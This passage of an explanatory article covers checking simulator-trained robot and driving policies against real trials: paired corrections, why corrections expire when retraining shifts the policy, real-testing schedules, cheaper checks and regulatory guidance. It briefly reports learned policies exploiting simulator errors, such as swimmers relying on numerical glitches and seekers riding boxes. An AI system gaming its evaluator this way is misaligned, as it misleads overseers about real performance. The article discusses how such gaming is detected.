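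The car's result is much better partly because the simulator rebuilt each scene from the recording of the real drive. The arm's second policy did well with most objects from the easier positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small remaining differences.

For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculate that matching the result without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but this figure excludes the 50 pairs used for training. The variance fell by only about 6%, equivalent to about 12 extra real tests.

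SureSim's margins of error are valid even for small samples, but only if the extra simulated objects come from the same population as the real ones. The real objects were toys the team had gathered, and the extra ones came from a library of 3D models. The team removed library objects that had no real counterpart but couldn't ensure that the two collections were alike.

Real attempts can't always be paired exactly with simulated ones. For a cube-stacking test in *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) couldn't measure the real cubes' positions precisely enough to copy them into the simulator. They instead trained a model to predict success from a photograph of the starting position, first on 5,000 simulated attempts and then on 100 real ones. They applied it to 200 photographs of other real starting positions, without running the robot, and corrected its predictions using real attempts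 it hadn't trained on. The resulting estimate of the success rate had lower variance than an estimate from the 100 real attempts alone. In a driving test, data from five earlier versions of a policy helped cut the variance of the estimate for the newest version by 38.4%, but the test used a detailed simulator in place of real driving.

The same arithmetic would work for simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues had people and language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks, so each task provides a human-simulator pair.

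These methods estimate an average score for one policy. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) points out that they don't address comparisons between robot policies. A developer can correct two policies' scores separately and subtract, but if each has a standard error of 0.037, the 95% margin on the difference is about 10 percentage points. An average is also a poor guide to rare accidents. If the arm breaks a cup once in 1,000 attempts, it has about a 90% chance of breaking none in 100 real trials.

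### Why the correction expires

The −0.12 applies only to the policy and the conditions that the developer paired. Suppose the average difference is −0.04 for dry cups and −0.44 for wet ones, and a fifth of the cups are wet. The overall difference is 0.8 × (−0.04) + 0.2 × (−0.44) = −0.12. If half the cups are wet the next month, it becomes −0.24, even though the policy and the simulator haven't changed. The developer can recalculate the average for the new mixture if they recorded which cups were wet, and otherwise needs new pairs.

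Further training changes the policy and favours behaviour that the simulator overrates. Suppose it raises the simulated score from 0.80 to 0.92 while the real score falls from 0.68 to 0.60. Subtracting the original gap of 0.12 would then give a corrected score of 0.80, which is 0.20 too high. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of methods for scoring robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) explain that such a correction is valid only while later attempts come from the same population as the attempts used to calculate it. Retraining changes that population, so they conclude that SureSim's correction would need recalculating. This is an inference, because SureSim's developers tested only fixed policies. Pessimistic penalties in training can slow the drift towards overrated actions, but they don't measure the size of the gap.

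*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) builds the correction into training. For each recorded real step, the method resets the simulator to the same state, repeats the action and compares the simulated result with the real one. It then uses the differences to correct what the policy learns from a larger set of simulated steps. This requires a simulator that can start from any recorded state, as MuJoCo can.

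### When to go back to reality

Scores from the training simulator are a poor guide to when to run real tests. In *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026), a humanoid robot learned to balance on one leg. Its training reward levelled off and barely correlated with success in a separate simulated test. The version that did best in that test was neither the last nor the one with the highest training reward. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022) trained three walking robots to navigate in one simulator and tested them in another. They always did worse in the second, and in all but one case the gap grew with more training.

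Real tests are scarce, though. At a 2026 robotics competition described in *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), each team had only a few chances a day to test on the real robot. Small tests can also fail to show that training made a policy worse. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that a robot opened the wrong drawer in 22.5% of real attempts before training against a learned visual reward and in 37.5% afterwards. With 40 attempts per policy, even that difference could have been due to chance.

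A practical schedule would therefore tie real tests to changes in the policy:

1. Pair real and simulated trials before training starts, to measure the initial gap.
2. Test again whenever the simulated score has risen by a set amount, such as 10 points, or the policy starts to behave in a new way. A fixed maximum interval covers periods when the score is flat.
3. Compare the real gain with the simulated gain since the last test. If the simulated score rose and the real one didn't, stop training, return to the last version that did well in reality, and look for the cause.
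4. Test the final policy on real cases that nobody used to choose between versions.

Wan and colleagues propose a similar comparison, in which they divide the policy's gain under scorers it never trained against by its gain in the training score. Here, real trials replace those scorers, and the numbers are invented.

| Test | Simulated score | Real score, 100 trials | Gap | Real gain / simulated gain |
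|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 52 | 8 | – |
| First | 72 | 61 | 11 | 0.75 |
| Second | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0.88 |
| Third | 92 | 60 | 32 | −0.67 |

The 8-point fall in the real score at the third test could be chance, because the margin of error on a difference between two such tests is about 13 points. The 20-point rise in the gap is well outside that margin, so the gap can give a clear warning before the real score does.

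A panel of other scorers costs less than real trials, so developers can use one between trials. But if the panel judges recordings from the same simulator, it can miss errors in the simulator's physics. For example, it can reject a cup left on its side but accept one held up by a physically impossible amount of friction.

### What cheaper checks can and can't find

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
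|---|---|---|
| Testing in a second simulator | Tricks that work in only one program | Anything both simulators get wrong or leave out |
| Changing details that shouldn't matter | Reliance on those details | Details nobody thought to change |
| Watching the highest-scoring runs | Impossible events | Errors that look normal |
| Testing on unused real cases | Any error that affects those cases | Rare or new conditions |

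A second simulator is most useful if it has a different physics engine, since two simulators built on the same engine share its errors. A large drop in score in the second simulator is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which simulator is wrong. Wong and colleagues cite a test in which one engine's errors in object positions were about three times another's, so a good policy could fail in the second simulator because that simulator is inaccurate.

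For the second check, a developer might repaint the simulated walls, move the camera slightly or halve the simulator's time step. Real physics has no time step, so a policy whose score drops sharply when the step changes was probably relying on a numerical error, as Sims's twitching swimmers did.

Watching the highest-scoring runs would have exposed the seekers that rode on boxes. Programs can do some of this checking by testing whether energy appears from nowhere or objects pass through each other. The measurements used to check a simulator can also contradict each other. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a real car's fast reversing turns with matched simulated ones. It found mismatches in lean and sideways acceleration that couldn't both be right, because a real car leans more when its sideways acceleration is greater.

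If both simulators leave out the same thing, the first three checks can all fail. Suppose neither models a battery that weakens with use. The policy scores well in both, nobody can vary the weakening because it isn't modeled, and the runs look normal. The three simulated users that all accepted a request for every flight detail at once shared a flaw of this kind. Real trials can reveal the problem, but only if some of them use a weak battery.

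Real cases are also the best test of a correction to the simulator. *Physical AI* describes a robot that struggles with a drawer at a customer's site. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, but the simulated drawer opens easily, so the simulator is missing whatever caused the trouble. After they correct the simulator and retrain the policy, they test the robot on other real drawers, at that site and elsewhere, because success on the original drawer alone could mean that the policy had learned only that drawer.

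### What regulators ask for

Regulators must decide how far to trust simulated tests that manufacturers submit as evidence. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on simulation for medical devices draws on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the engineering society ASME. A manufacturer first states the question and exactly how it will use the model to answer it. It then rates the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Higher risk calls for stronger evidence that the code solves its equations correctly, that its results match experiments, and that those experiments are relevant to the model's intended use.

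The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles let manufacturers use simulation for part of their evidence if they show that the whole set of simulation tools is credible. They must document the tools, the data and the staff's expertise, test how sensitive the results are to the inputs, and compare simulated results with those from physical tests.

Both sets of rules judge a simulator for a stated purpose, so a good match on dry roads is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate on ice. The American guidance covers models built from physics or other scientific first principles, such as a physics-based simulation of a heart valve. It excludes machine-learning models, such as a language model playing a patient.
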